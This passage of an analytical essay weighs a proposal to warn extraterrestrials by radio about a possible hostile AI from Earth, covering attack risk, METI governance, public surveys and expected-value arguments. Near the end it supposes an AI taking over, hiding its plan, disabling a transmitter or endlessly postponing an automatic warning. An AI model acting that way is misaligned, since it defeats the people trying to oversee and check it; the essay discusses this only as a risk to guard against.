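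Suppose a hostile AI from Earth would ruin *N* other civilizations, and that listeners put the chance of such an AI at *q*. Destroying Earth would eliminate one civilization for certain and save *qN* on average, so it seems justified if *q* is greater than 1/*N*. That threshold is 10% with ten civilizations at risk and 0.1% with 1,000. In a crowded galaxy, listeners who cared about everyone might be quicker to strike than those who cared only about themselves.

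This calculation assumes that the strike works and that there is no gentler option. Watchers in the solar system might be able to switch off a machine, but listeners 100 light-years away would have much cruder weapons. By Korhonen's figures, a one-ton projectile would release 3.3 gigatons of energy at half the speed of light, about half as much as all the world's nuclear weapons, and 131 gigatons at 99% of the speed of light.

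Earth's best protection is that a strike would probably come too late to be useful. Suppose an AI takes over in 2032 and needs 31 years to dismantle Mercury before it can launch its fleet, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate. A weapon traveling at 99% of the speed of light could arrive before the launch only from within 18 light-years, where there are about 90 stars. Anyone farther away would hit either a planet that the AI had already left or one that had turned out to be safe. Listeners who understood that the danger was coming soon would do better to work on their own defenses. But they might not understand the timing, and even if they did, they might be frightened enough to attack anyway in case the AI was late.

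A suspicious listener might also see the warning as bait. A civilization could claim to be weak now but deadly soon in order to find out who would attack first. This suspicion could discourage a strike, but only by making the warning less believable.

### What Earth has already given away

Miller and Turchin dismiss fears of the dark forest because Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. Turchin and Denkenberger add that nobody has attacked yet, which suggests that signs of life alone do not provoke an attack. They note that this evidence is biased, because people would not be here to discuss it if someone had attacked.

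Signs of technology are much newer. Cortellesi lists industrial gases, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators, and city lights at night. He argues that METI differs from these signs only in degree, because they all reveal a technological civilization. But light from the early industrial age has traveled only about 200 light-years, and radio signals little more than 100.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate how far away listeners with a square kilometer of antenna could detect Earth's radio signals. They could detect the steady carrier wave of a single television station from about 50 light-years away, and patient listeners could use these waves to map the transmitters' positions. Military radar beams would be detectable from much farther away, once the beams had traveled that far. Past messages to the stars were harder to detect than these stray signals, so another weak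 message would add little to the chance that someone notices Earth.

The signals that carry what people say to each other can't be detected from nearly as far away. The same listeners could pick up the broadband signals of television programs and mobile phones from at most 0.03 light-years away, about 1,900 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Beyond that, they could learn from Earth's radio signals and atmosphere that it has life, industry and radio, but they couldn't learn anything about humanity's plans for AI.

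Older civilizations might guess without a warning that humans had built an AI, if they had built one themselves within a century or two of inventing radio and expected humans to do the same. Civilizations that had never built one would learn the most from a warning.

In the discussion of Miller and Turchin's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone asked why aliens wouldn't already know exactly what is happening on Earth. The answer was that nearby aliens don't yet know how reckless people are going to be with other life in the universe. That is a fair defense of the warning's usefulness, but it undermines the claim that the warning is safe. The message can protect only listeners who don't already know that people may build a dangerous AI, and telling them might provoke an attack.

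### How common hostile civilizations are

The risk also depends on how many civilizations would attack. Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tries to estimate this from human history. He counts the invasions that 51 countries carried out between 1915 and 2022. He multiplies each country's share of these invasions by its share of world military spending, then divides the total by the world's 195 countries. This gives 0.026%, which he raises to 0.028% to be cautious.

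The frequency of invasions on Earth has fallen by about 1.15% a year while energy use has grown. If both trends continue for 260 years, by which time humanity might be able to travel to nearby stars, the estimated chance that a civilization is hostile falls to 0.0014%. Caballero multiplies that by an upper estimate of 15,785 civilizations in the Milky Way and gets 0.22 hostile ones.

The starting figure doesn't measure how warlike people are. If every country had invaded others ten times as often, each country's share of the total would be the same, and so would the 0.026%. A simpler measure, the share of countries that have invaded others, gives a much higher estimate. That share is 26% (51 countries), and if 26% of the 15,785 civilizations were hostile, there would be about 4,100 hostile civilizations.

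Caballero then divides the 0.22 hostile civilizations by 40 billion habitable planets to find the chance that a message reaches one of them. The answer should be about 5.5 in a trillion, but he reports a figure 100 times as high, apparently because he converted it to a percentage twice. He also compares this chance with that of a giant asteroid impact, although the first is per message and the second is per year.

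Even if this estimate were perfect, it would only measure how often civilizations attack neighbors that have not threatened them. To assess the warning, we would need to know what share would attack a planet whose own inhabitants say it may soon become deadly. Human history offers some evidence on preventive war, but only from one species. Haqq-Misra and colleagues decline to estimate how likely contact is to do harm, which seems the more honest choice.

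How many civilizations are near Earth matters more than whether they are friendly or hostile. On Sandberg and colleagues' median estimate, the chance that any civilization lies within 100 light-years is roughly 1 in 20 million, so both attack and rescue from nearby are very unlikely.

### Whether AI or aliens are the nearer danger

When a reader warned that such a message might invite somebody to wipe humanity out, Turchin answered that there are two theories to choose between. In the first, dangerous AI is impossible and aliens are near and slow to develop, so METI is dangerous. In the second, superintelligence is possible soon and aliens are far away, so AI is the main threat and METI hardly matters. He concluded that the choice depends on the general argument about AI risk.

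Turchin and Denkenberger point out that aliens who could attack Earth could probably have visited it long ago. If aliens are nearby but have not come, their technology must be limited, and there should be few such aliens if AI makes civilizations powerful quickly. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years can therefore reasonably worry less about an attack from another star.

But the two theories leave out other possibilities. AI could be close while watchers are already here and able to respond before it takes over. AI could also be possible but not arrive soon, because people might take the danger seriously and decide not to build it. Earth would then have no superintelligence to defend it when a weapon launched from 100 light-years away arrived in 2327. The warning is partly meant to alarm the public, so it could help persuade people to stop building dangerous AI after its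 senders had already told nearby civilizations to expect one.

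## Who may send it, and what campaigning for it costs

If a broadcast provoked an attack, people who had never heard of the plan would suffer along with its senders. No binding international rule settles who may take that risk for everyone.

The newest guidelines are in the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1 June 2026) from the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body whose SETI committee has advised astronomers since the 1980s. The Academy asks SETI researchers to cooperate with international consultations, through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, before anyone answers a confirmed signal. Until those consultations finish, "no reply should be sent". A footnote excludes messages sent before any confirmed detection. Nobody has confirmed one, so the declaration doesn't cover the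 warning.

The SETI post-detection guidelines have no legal standing to forbid anything, as Cooper (2026) notes in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), who drafted the guidelines as committee members, write in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they decided against asking institutions to sign. They expected further argument over the clause on replies, which they had first made stricter than the 2010 version and then softened. Nobody has yet written the procedures for the consultations.

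Consulting widely is hard even among specialists. In its press release, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) describes an update that involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners. But Garrett and colleagues report inviting over 350 people to comment on the August 2025 draft and receiving 30 responses.

### The 1995 draft and the calls for a moratorium

A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics proposed rules for messages like this one in its *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995). Under the draft, the UN General Assembly would consider deciding whether to send a message and what to put in it. Any message would be sent on behalf of all humankind, and the public would see the text beforehand. No state would transmit before international consultations, or cooperate with anyone who ignored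 the principles.

The Academy presented the draft to the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space in 2000. According to *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (Bilder, 2020), scientists and institutions still had no opportunity to endorse it twenty years later. The General Assembly had briefly considered extraterrestrial intelligence in 1977 and asked its space office for a document on messages to other civilizations, but Bilder cites a former director of that office who says little followed.

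A private sender could easily publish the warning's text in advance, but could not honestly claim to speak for humankind. This matters most for the reciprocity rule, which contains a promise that nobody has authorized Miller and Turchin to make.

Billingham and Benford object to exempting first messages from consultation. They point out that nobody objected when the Academy proposed consultations before a reply, when people would at least have the other side's signal to study. They think the case for consulting is stronger when people know nothing about the other side. They want a moratorium on all METI until there is an international consensus, and they compare it with NASA's precautions against microbes from space, which included quarantining the Apollo 11 crew because nobody could say the risk was zero. In 2015, 28 scientists signed a statement asking for a worldwide discussion before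 any further message. According to Cortellesi, John Gertz, a prominent opponent of METI, goes further and wants governments to ban deliberate signals to other stars at any power above that of a television broadcast.

A fair objection to Billingham and Benford is that a confirmed detection changes the stakes, because a reply goes to somebody known to exist, whereas a first message will probably reach nobody. That is a reason to treat regulating first messages as less urgent, but it doesn't give the senders any authority of their own.

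### What the law requires

Bilder, who writes on international law, finds no binding agreement that specifically addresses SETI or METI. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty comes closest. Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and requires that they be carried out for the benefit of all countries. Article XI commits states that conduct activities in space to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about those activities as far as practicable. It is unclear whether transmitting from the ground counts as an activity in space. Even if it does, a sender who announced the warning would meet the duty to inform, and the treaty has no procedure for refusing permission.

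*Radioreglement 1979* (2023), the International Telecommunication Union's radio regulations, requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to avoid harmful interference with other countries' services. A sender would therefore need a suitable frequency and, in practice, a license from a national regulator. These rules protect other users of the spectrum but don't make anyone responsible for judging whether the message is wise.

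Bilder considers a treaty premature because contact seems remote, few countries do this kind of research, and a treaty that few countries ratified might weaken the voluntary principles that scientists already tend to follow. He would prefer a non-binding declaration from the General Assembly. But his confidence rests on the professional responsibility of astronomers, and most of the people who want to send the warning are not astronomers.

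### Why the most optimistic sender decides

Turchin argues that one party could send the warning alone, because discussion would not produce a consensus for many years. When a reader took this as a refusal to debate, he explained that he was only stating a fact. People have argued about METI for decades and both sides are entrenched.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain what goes wrong when everyone reasons this way. Several people could each take some step that affects all of them. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each makes an honest estimate of the step's value, with some random error. If each acts on their own estimate, the group's decision depends on whoever has the highest one. The authors call this the unilateralist's curse. If *p* is the chance that any one person mistakes a harmful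 step for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In their example, the harm from the step equals the typical error, which makes *p* about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is about 50% if four people can act and 97% if 20 can.

The curse also works in reverse. If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic person decides, and one mistaken veto can stop a good idea. The same model gives these results for five possible senders:

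| Rule | Chance that a harmful message goes out | Chance that a useful message is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may send | 58% | 0.01% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Turchin has a point about consensus. Requiring everyone to agree before anyone transmits would probably block even an excellent message. But the alternative to unanimity is a vote, because letting anyone act alone would be just as bad. One sender could transmit a harmful message over everyone else's objections.

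The model assumes that people make independent mistakes. Those who might send this warning have read many of the same essays on AI risk, so their errors probably overlap. That makes the curse milder, because twenty people who share one opinion are no more likely to send the warning than one person who holds it. It also makes a vote among them less useful, which is a reason to include people outside their circle.

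Bostrom and colleagues propose that, when discussion is impractical, someone thinking of acting alone should imagine a vote among everyone able to take the step, and go ahead only if a majority would probably approve. Imagining a vote is quick, so the slowness of the METI debate doesn't excuse anyone from doing it. If the voters were SETI researchers, the warning would probably lose. Michael Garrett, who chairs the Academy's SETI committee, told Cooper he was sure its members would advise against replying even to a confirmed signal and would say that METI "isn't actually a very useful thing". They might judge a warning more favorably than a greeting, but it seems unwise to count on that.

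A would-be sender could object that progress often depends on people who ignore the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. They also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. Including the public suits the warning's supporters better than the first version of the rule, since everyone on Earth has a stake in the warning and surveys give some idea of how the public would vote.

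### How long to wait

The main risk of consultation is that an AI might take over before it ends. If the chance of a takeover is 5% a year, a one-year review loses about 5% of whatever good the warning would do, and a ten-year review loses about 40%. If a harmful broadcast would do as much damage as a useful one would do good, and the review could reliably tell which it was, a one-year review is still worthwhile when the chance that the message is harmful exceeds about 5%, and a ten-year review when it exceeds about 29%.

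That favors a short review with a fixed end, and there is a precedent. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause certain experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines, well under a year after the pause began. But the microbiologists had a reason to settle, because they all wanted to resume their work. Many opponents of METI would be content if nobody ever transmitted again, so a moratorium without a deadline would give them what they want.

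### Whether anyone could stop it

Some people think rules about replying to aliens are pointless because no one can enforce them. An article in Inverse says any serious amateur with a fairly powerful transmitter could reply anyway. It also quotes a critic who calls the demand for international agreement before a reply "just nutty", since there is no hurry if the aliens are 300 light-years away.

This is true of weak signals, such as Lone Signal's, which even a very large receiver at the nearest star could not have detected. The transmitters that could send a readable signal to a nearby star belong to a few institutions, which can refuse to send one. Cortellesi, who supports METI, complains that its opponents have repeatedly stopped its advocates from getting time on large radio telescopes. Goldstone belongs to NASA, a US government agency, so a warning sent from there would need the agency's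 approval and, under the 1995 draft, would count as a message from a state.

Institutions do sometimes agree to transmit messages. Zaitsev got time on the 70-meter dish at Evpatoria, and Bilder mentions a 2017 message that METI International, a group founded to promote such transmissions, sent from an antenna in Norway toward a star 12.4 light-years away. Neither transmission required approval from any international body. One willing observatory director is enough, so the unilateralist's curse applies to directors as well as to senders.

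A person with a private transmitter can send a warning without permission, but hardly any alien could detect it. Anyone who wants to send a stronger signal has to persuade an institution, which will ask what astronomers, its funders and the public think.

### What the public thinks about messaging aliens

Anton, Bohlander and Elliott (2025) collected 6,515 usable responses from 88 countries for *The global survey "Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence"*, the largest recent survey. Of the respondents, 47.8% agreed that humans should send messages to make contact even if this reveals Earth's location, and 35.1% disagreed. The researchers also asked who should decide whether to send messages, and respondents could approve of more than one answer.

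| Who should decide on a first message | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Scientific associations | 72.6% |
| A global referendum | 61.3% |
| International organizations such as the UN | 45.9% |
| Individual scientists | 21.1% |
| Commercial enterprises | 16.0% |
| National governments | 14.4% |

Turchin's lone sender and NASA would both rate poorly with the survey's respondents. But the sample is far from representative, as Anton and colleagues acknowledge. Over half the respondents came from Germany, three-quarters were men, and 60% thought aliens had already visited Earth.

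YouGov's *Do Britons believe in alien life*, a poll of 2,244 British adults, reports that 54% support scientists sending messages into deep space and 20% oppose it. Field (2025), in *Belief in alien life*, dates the poll to 17 and 18 February 2025. When asked what people should do if aliens were proven to exist, only 25% wanted to make contact, 37% preferred to stay hidden, and 38% didn't know. Many people seem to like the idea of sending messages as long as they don't expect anybody to be there. Americans are also wary. In YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026), an April survey of 1,105 US citizens, 25% thought an alien visit would have a negative effect on civilization and 14% a positive one.

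None of these surveys included a question about a warning. A warning about a danger from Earth might be less popular than a greeting because it sounds like a provocation, or more popular because it sounds responsible.

Senders have sometimes let the public contribute to messages, a much smaller concession than letting people vote on whether to transmit. According to Discover's *How the COVID-19 Pandemic is Preparing Humanity for First Contact*, three people designed the plaques on NASA's Pioneer spacecraft in three weeks, whereas a 2008 transmission consisted of photos, drawings and texts that a social media site had gathered, and the European Space Agency broadcast 3,775 messages from around the world in 2016.

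### The price of looking strange

Miller and Turchin give two sentences to their worry about the AI safety movement's credibility and don't estimate how large the damage might be.

The same worry came up years earlier in *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a discussion among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. Someone had asked for sources on behalf of a New York Times journalist. One commenter advised telling the journalist that there was no strong consensus in the movement against SETI, and worried about future articles claiming that "EAs are afraid of germs, AIs, and aliens". Readers of such articles may take risks that many people have studied closely less seriously because they are listed with aliens, which few have.

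SETI already has an image problem. Cortellesi says a "giggle factor" makes it harder to fund, and in 1993 the US Congress cancelled NASA's SETI program after a senator had ridiculed it as a hunt for Martians. This is only one case, and the program's cost also played a part in the debate, but it shows that ridicule can hurt even a modest project that only listens. An AI safety group that campaigned to warn aliens would add SETI's image problem to its own.

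An odd proposal might also help, by getting attention that sober reports don't or by making ordinary demands, such as safety testing, look moderate. Miller and Turchin offer no evidence either way. The effect probably depends on who makes the proposal. A large organization could easily disown a stunt by two individuals, but its own campaign would affect every meeting its staff had with legislators.

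The reader who asked about Andromeda also wanted focus groups and polls before anyone went further. He wanted to know what the general public, astronomers, congressional staff and NASA employees would think of the idea, and whether it was strange enough to significantly reduce the movement's credibility. Turchin answered his technical questions but not these. Nobody appears to have tested the proposal on the public since then.

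Researchers could easily test whether the plan to warn aliens would undermine warnings about AI on Earth. They could show one group a short statement about the dangers of AI and another group the same statement plus the plan, then ask both how worried they are about AI and how much they trust the people making the statement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust from 50% to 45%, they would need about 1,600 people in each group, which an online panel could supply for perhaps a few thousand dollars. They should interview legislative staff and astronomers separately, because a campaign could amuse the public and still alienate the few people whose cooperation it needs.

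Campaigners can't avoid ridicule by following the proper procedure. Asking the UN, the Academy and national space agencies for permission would take years of public advocacy for a proposal that looks strange, and campaigners would be ridiculed even if permission was refused. A sudden private broadcast would attract ridicule for a shorter time, but it would also break the norm that most SETI researchers support, so it might offend the scientists journalists would ask for comment.

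### Whether it would make the danger vivid

Against this cost stands the signal to other humans, which Miller and Turchin hope would make the danger concrete.

Cortellesi thinks the Arecibo message and the records aboard the Voyager spacecraft make more sense as messages to humans about SETI than as practical attempts to reach aliens. People admired them as such, and hardly anybody minded that aliens were unlikely to find them. People would be less forgiving of a warning because its supporters want it to be taken literally. Once a journalist worked out how few listeners could detect it, news coverage might describe it as a publicity stunt by people who claim to be terrified of AI.

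The case for the broadcast is also harder to accept than an ordinary statement about AI, because people have to believe both that AI could escape control and that aliens might be listening. Someone who accepts the first claim but laughs at the second may end up taking both less seriously. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It received worldwide coverage, and people could understand it without believing in aliens.

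The warning's political effect on Earth would depend heavily on who sent it. A UN General Assembly vote to tell other civilizations that humanity might be about to lose control of its AI would be a startling political statement. But governments that could agree to send that warning could presumably also agree to limit AI, which would do far more good. A private group could send the same message tomorrow, but most people would see it as only that group's opinion.

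Much of the benefit on Earth might come from debating the message before it is sent. Supporters could publish a draft and ask the UN's space committee to discuss it. People who had never thought about the subject would then hear diplomats discuss whether to warn other civilizations about a dangerous AI from Earth. If the debate went badly, supporters could drop the plan, but they could not recall a signal they had already sent.

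## Weighing small chances against large stakes

Even people who defend the warning don't expect it to work. When a reader of Miller and Turchin's post put the chance that any signal would help an alien at nearly zero, someone replied that the chance was extremely low. But the benefit would be enormous and a broadcast costs very little, so expected value might still favor sending many broadcasts. An action's expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added together. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives is therefore worth as much as saving 1,000 lives for certain.

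The same reply gave two reasons not to set the probability too low. Nobody has explained the Fermi paradox, so confident estimates of how many civilizations exist may be badly wrong. Anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that we find ourselves in this situation, may also suggest that civilizations like ours are more common than they seem. The anthropic argument supports the proposal more strongly, because civilizations at our stage could use a warning and couldn't attack us. Doubts about the Fermi paradox raise the estimated chance of every kind of listener, including hostile ones.

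### What people owe to other worlds

The benefit of a warning is supposed to be enormous because an AI spreading from Earth would wrong every living world it could reach. Miller and Turchin argue that any utilitarian must therefore accept "a clear and urgent duty" to reduce the risk in any way possible.

Turchin and Denkenberger give two reasons to care about the aliens. The first is universalist ethics, in which the suffering and death of sentient beings matter equally wherever they live. The second is functional decision theory, in which people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. If humans decide not to kill aliens, aliens who reason the same way may decide not to kill humans.

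Both reasons seem sound, but they are not enough to justify the proposal. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that an aligned AI could also wipe out other civilizations by colonizing space, or prevent them from appearing by taking the planets where they would have evolved. A duty to alien life would therefore also restrict what people do with an aligned AI, but the warning covers only unaligned AI.

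Most living worlds also have no radio. Life on Earth is about four billion years old, and people have had radio telescopes for less than a century. If other planets are similar, there are some 40 million living worlds for each one inside the vulnerable window. Preventing the AI would protect all of them, but a warning can't protect a planet of microbes or dinosaurs, so its supporters can't count protecting every living world among its benefits.

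A utilitarian duty is a duty to do whatever does the most good, so it would require people to send the warning only if no other use of the same effort would do more good.

### A formula for the value of a message

Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, gives a formula for the value *U* of sending a message:

*U* = *p*⟨*M*⟩ − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that somebody detects the message, ⟨*M*⟩ is the average value of what they do in response, and *C* is the cost. If ⟨*M*⟩ is negative, contact does more harm than good on average, and a stronger transmitter makes things worse.

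Haqq-Misra argues that nobody can determine the sign of ⟨*M*⟩ in advance, and he offers a proof based on the halting problem, the problem of deciding, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it correctly in every case. Haqq-Misra imagines one program that uses all the available evidence to work out whether contact would be good or bad, and a second that stops if and only if the first reaches an answer. Asking whether the evidence settles the matter is then the same as asking whether the second program stops, so he concludes that the value of contact is undecidable too.

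This proof runs in the wrong direction. To prove that a problem is undecidable, you have to show that solving it would also solve the halting problem. Haqq-Misra shows only that a solution to the halting problem would help with his problem. His method could also turn an easy question, such as whether 7 is a prime number, into a question about whether some program stops.

His practical claim, that only an actual detection could show whether contact would be good for humanity, doesn't depend on the proof and is probably close to the truth. But people can act without being certain of the answer. Someone who thinks contact is more likely to help than to hurt, and that the benefit and harm would be similar in size, has a positive ⟨*M*⟩ and can act on it.

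Haqq-Misra describes three policies for people who have to decide anyway:

- Precautionary malevolence assumes that contact would be harmful, so nobody should transmit until SETI finds someone.
- Assumed benevolence takes ⟨*M*⟩ to be zero or better, so people should transmit if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.
- Preliminary neutrality sets ⟨*M*⟩ to zero, which leaves only the cost. Anyone willing to pay may transmit, but all transmissions should stop for a global discussion once somebody detects aliens.

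He supports neutrality partly by noting that no one has replied to the few past messages that could have been answered by now. That is weak evidence, given how hard those messages were to detect. Neutrality is also harder to defend for the warning than for a greeting, because telling listeners that Earth may become dangerous gives them a specific reason to act against it.

The formula counts only benefits and harms to humanity, but the warning is partly meant to help its recipients. An earlier version by Haqq-Misra and colleagues includes a term for benefits that don't depend on a reply, such as public education, and any effect the warning had on an AI would belong in that term. This version also sets the value of contact to zero if humanity dies out before a reply could arrive. That makes sense for most messages, but a warning about an AI would matter most to its recipients if humanity had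 died out.

### A worked example

A fuller calculation needs separate terms for the listeners, the AI, a possible attack and Earth's credibility. All the inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some civilization detects the warning, which is far higher than the earlier estimates. Suppose also that every civilization, including ours, has 10 billion lives, and that a year of transmission costs $3.7 million. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of one young child for every $3,710 donated. At that price, $3.7 million would prevent about 1,000 deaths.

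| Effect | Assumption | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| Helping listeners | If somebody detects the warning, a 1% chance that it saves them | +10,000 |
| Deterring an AI | A 1 in 10 million chance that it prevents a fatal takeover, even if nobody detects it | +1,000 |
| Losing credibility | If somebody detects it, a 10% chance that distrust costs 100 million lives' worth of cooperation | −1,000 |
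| Cost | $3.7 million | −1,000 |
| Provoking an attack | If somebody detects it, a 0.8% chance that they destroy Earth because of it | −8,000 |
| Total | | +1,000 |

On these numbers, people should send the warning. But if the chance of provoking an attack is 1% instead of 0.8%, that term becomes −10,000 and the total −1,000. The result changes sign at 0.9%, and nobody can estimate the chance nearly that precisely. Caballero's figures for human invasions don't help, because they don't measure how listeners would react to this message.

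Raising the stakes doesn't fix this. Suppose counting future generations makes every civilization and the lost cooperation worth 1,000 times as much. Every term except the monetary cost then grows by a factor of 1,000, and the break-even chance of provocation rises from 0.9% to just under 1%. The money becomes irrelevant, but an attack on Earth becomes worse by the same factor as a rescue becomes better.

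The probability of detection works in a similar way. Multiplying the earlier middle estimates for the chance of a civilization within 100 light-years and the chance of listeners looking at the right time gives about 1 in 38 billion. The expected benefit of helping listeners is then about 0.003 lives, and the expected loss from provocation is about 0.002. Only the financial cost and the effect on the AI still matter, and the AI would know that almost certainly nobody had heard the warning. In a nearly empty galaxy, the warning is probably a waste of money, but it isn't dangerous.

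An expected-value calculation averages over possible galaxies, from nearly empty to crowded, and the crowded ones dominate the average, as they did for Sandberg and colleagues. The argument that the upside is enormous therefore depends mostly on the possibility that the galaxy is crowded, which is also when an attack is most likely. Sending many messages instead of one doesn't help, because it raises the chances of both rescue and attack.

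### Whether tiny chances should count at all

Many people would reject the argument regardless of the arithmetic, because they don't think a tiny chance of a vast benefit should guide decisions. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is the best-known illustration. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger says he has magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep a promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. At those odds, the promise is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

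It is hard to say what Pascal's mistake is, even though it seems obvious that he makes one. Assigning a smaller probability to the mugger's promise doesn't help him, because the mugger can always promise more. The mugger also doesn't need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), Balfour has him appeal to plausible facts about the long-term future, which everyday choices have some minute chance of affecting. This version is closer to the argument for warning extraterrestrials, which also relies on a real but remote possibility.

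Wilkinson defends fanaticism, a view most people find absurd. It holds that for any modest good you could have for certain, and any probability, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life and on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He argues that refusing such gambles leads to worse problems than accepting them.

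One of his arguments proceeds in small steps. It seems better to save 10 billion people with a probability of 0.999999 than to save one person for certain. It also seems better to lower that probability by another millionth of itself if doing so vastly increases the number of people saved. After about 14 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million, yet every trade looked like an improvement. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every theory must either be "reckless" and accept such gambles, be "timid" and hold that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for so small a loss of probability, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

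In his other main argument, Wilkinson shows that people who reject fanaticism may have to choose the long shot over the sure thing merely because they are unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, which nobody can change. They would also know that they would stop preferring the long shot whatever archaeologists discovered. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism itself.

He also answers the objection that a person makes too few such gambles for any to succeed. How well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so even gambles with very low odds will sometimes succeed if enough people take them.

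Wilkinson's strong arguments make it hard to dismiss the warning just because it is unlikely to work. But the loser of the gamble he defends gets nothing, whereas a failed warning might provoke an attack or teach another civilization to build an AI that destroys its neighbors. Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that a fanatic has to give tiny chances of extreme disaster the same weight as tiny chances of extreme benefit. A fanatic therefore has to take the warning's unlikely consequences seriously, but still needs to work out whether the good ones outweigh the bad.

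Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, suggest when people can ignore such possibilities. Pascal thinks about the bliss the mugger might give him for handing over his wallet, but forgets that some other stranger might give him the same bliss for keeping it. If he has no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities cancel out and he should keep his money. This argument works well against the suggestion that a message to aliens might persuade the owners of a simulation to keep it running, since it might just as easily persuade them to switch it off. It works less well for rescue and attack, because people can give specific reasons for expecting each and so have to compare them instead of assuming that they cancel.

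### Better uses of the same effort

A positive expected value is not enough to justify the warning, because the same money and attention could go elsewhere. A critic in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion called the plan a "whimsical sci-fi idea" and said the resources could save someone's life in sub-Saharan Africa. At GiveWell's 2019 figure, the money for even a $10,000 broadcast could save two or three lives. The choice is almost the same as in Wilkinson's example, except that nobody knows whether the long shot does more good than harm. If the expected good and harm roughly balance, even a fanatic should spend the money on bed nets instead.

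Work on AI safety is a closer alternative because it has the same purpose. Miller and Turchin themselves say that a warning would be "far less effective" than preventing an unaligned superintelligence. In the example above, the warning's benefits from helping listeners and deterring an AI are together worth 11,000 lives. Suppose $10 billion of safety research would cut the chance of a fatal takeover by one percentage point, and that each dollar contributes equally. Then $3.7 million would cut it by about 3.7 in a million, which is worth 37,000 lives on Earth alone. The research would also protect every alien world the AI could have reached, including those without radios, and it wouldn't provoke anyone.

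A supporter could answer that these aren't real alternatives, because an observatory might lend an idle dish that it would never lend to AI researchers. That is a fair point about money, but campaigners would still use up time and credibility that they could have put into AI policy, and that loss probably matters more.

Publishing the text without transmitting it, as Turchin did with his letter to future AIs, takes almost no money or effort. In the table's terms, publication keeps whatever influence the text has on an AI and removes the risk of provocation. It also gives up the chance of helping listeners, so anyone who wants to transmit the text as well has to show that this chance outweighs the danger of transmitting.

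### The value of waiting

Because nobody can recall a signal, delay is valuable if people might learn something in the meantime.

Suppose people think a detected warning is equally likely to have a 0.2% or a 1% chance of provoking an attack. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, the warning is worth +7,000 lives if the chance is 0.2% and −1,000 if it is 1%, so sending it now is worth 3,000 on average. If research could reveal the true chance, they would send the warning only if it was 0.2%, which makes the research plan worth 3,500. But with the same 5% yearly chance of a takeover as before, the plan's value falls to 3,000 after three years. They should wait if the research would take less than about three years, and otherwise send the warning now.

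Haqq-Misra objects to a moratorium because, if the research would reveal nothing, waiting only loses value. If only a detection can show whether contact is dangerous, promising to wait for better evidence means promising not to transmit until SETI succeeds. He is probably right about the risk of an attack, but people could learn a good deal about the other terms in the calculation within a year or two by testing a draft on strangers and on AI models. If readers misunderstood the draft and the models ignored it, there would be little benefit to weigh against the danger. Haqq-Misra also expects new telescopes to lower the cost of messaging by giving senders a better list of target planets, but this would take decades, which may be too slow for a warning.

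Miller and Turchin want to send the warning "while we still control our radio transmitters", and nobody knows how long that will be. One compromise is to write and test the message, get permission to use a transmitter, and wait to send it until the danger looks imminent. Distant listeners would lose little by the delay, since a warning sent a month before a hostile program would still arrive a month before it.

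That month would be hard to recognize, because an AI planning a takeover would try to hide its plan and might disable the transmitter first. People could build a system that sent the message automatically unless someone kept postponing it. But an AI could keep postponing it, and a fault could send the warning by accident.
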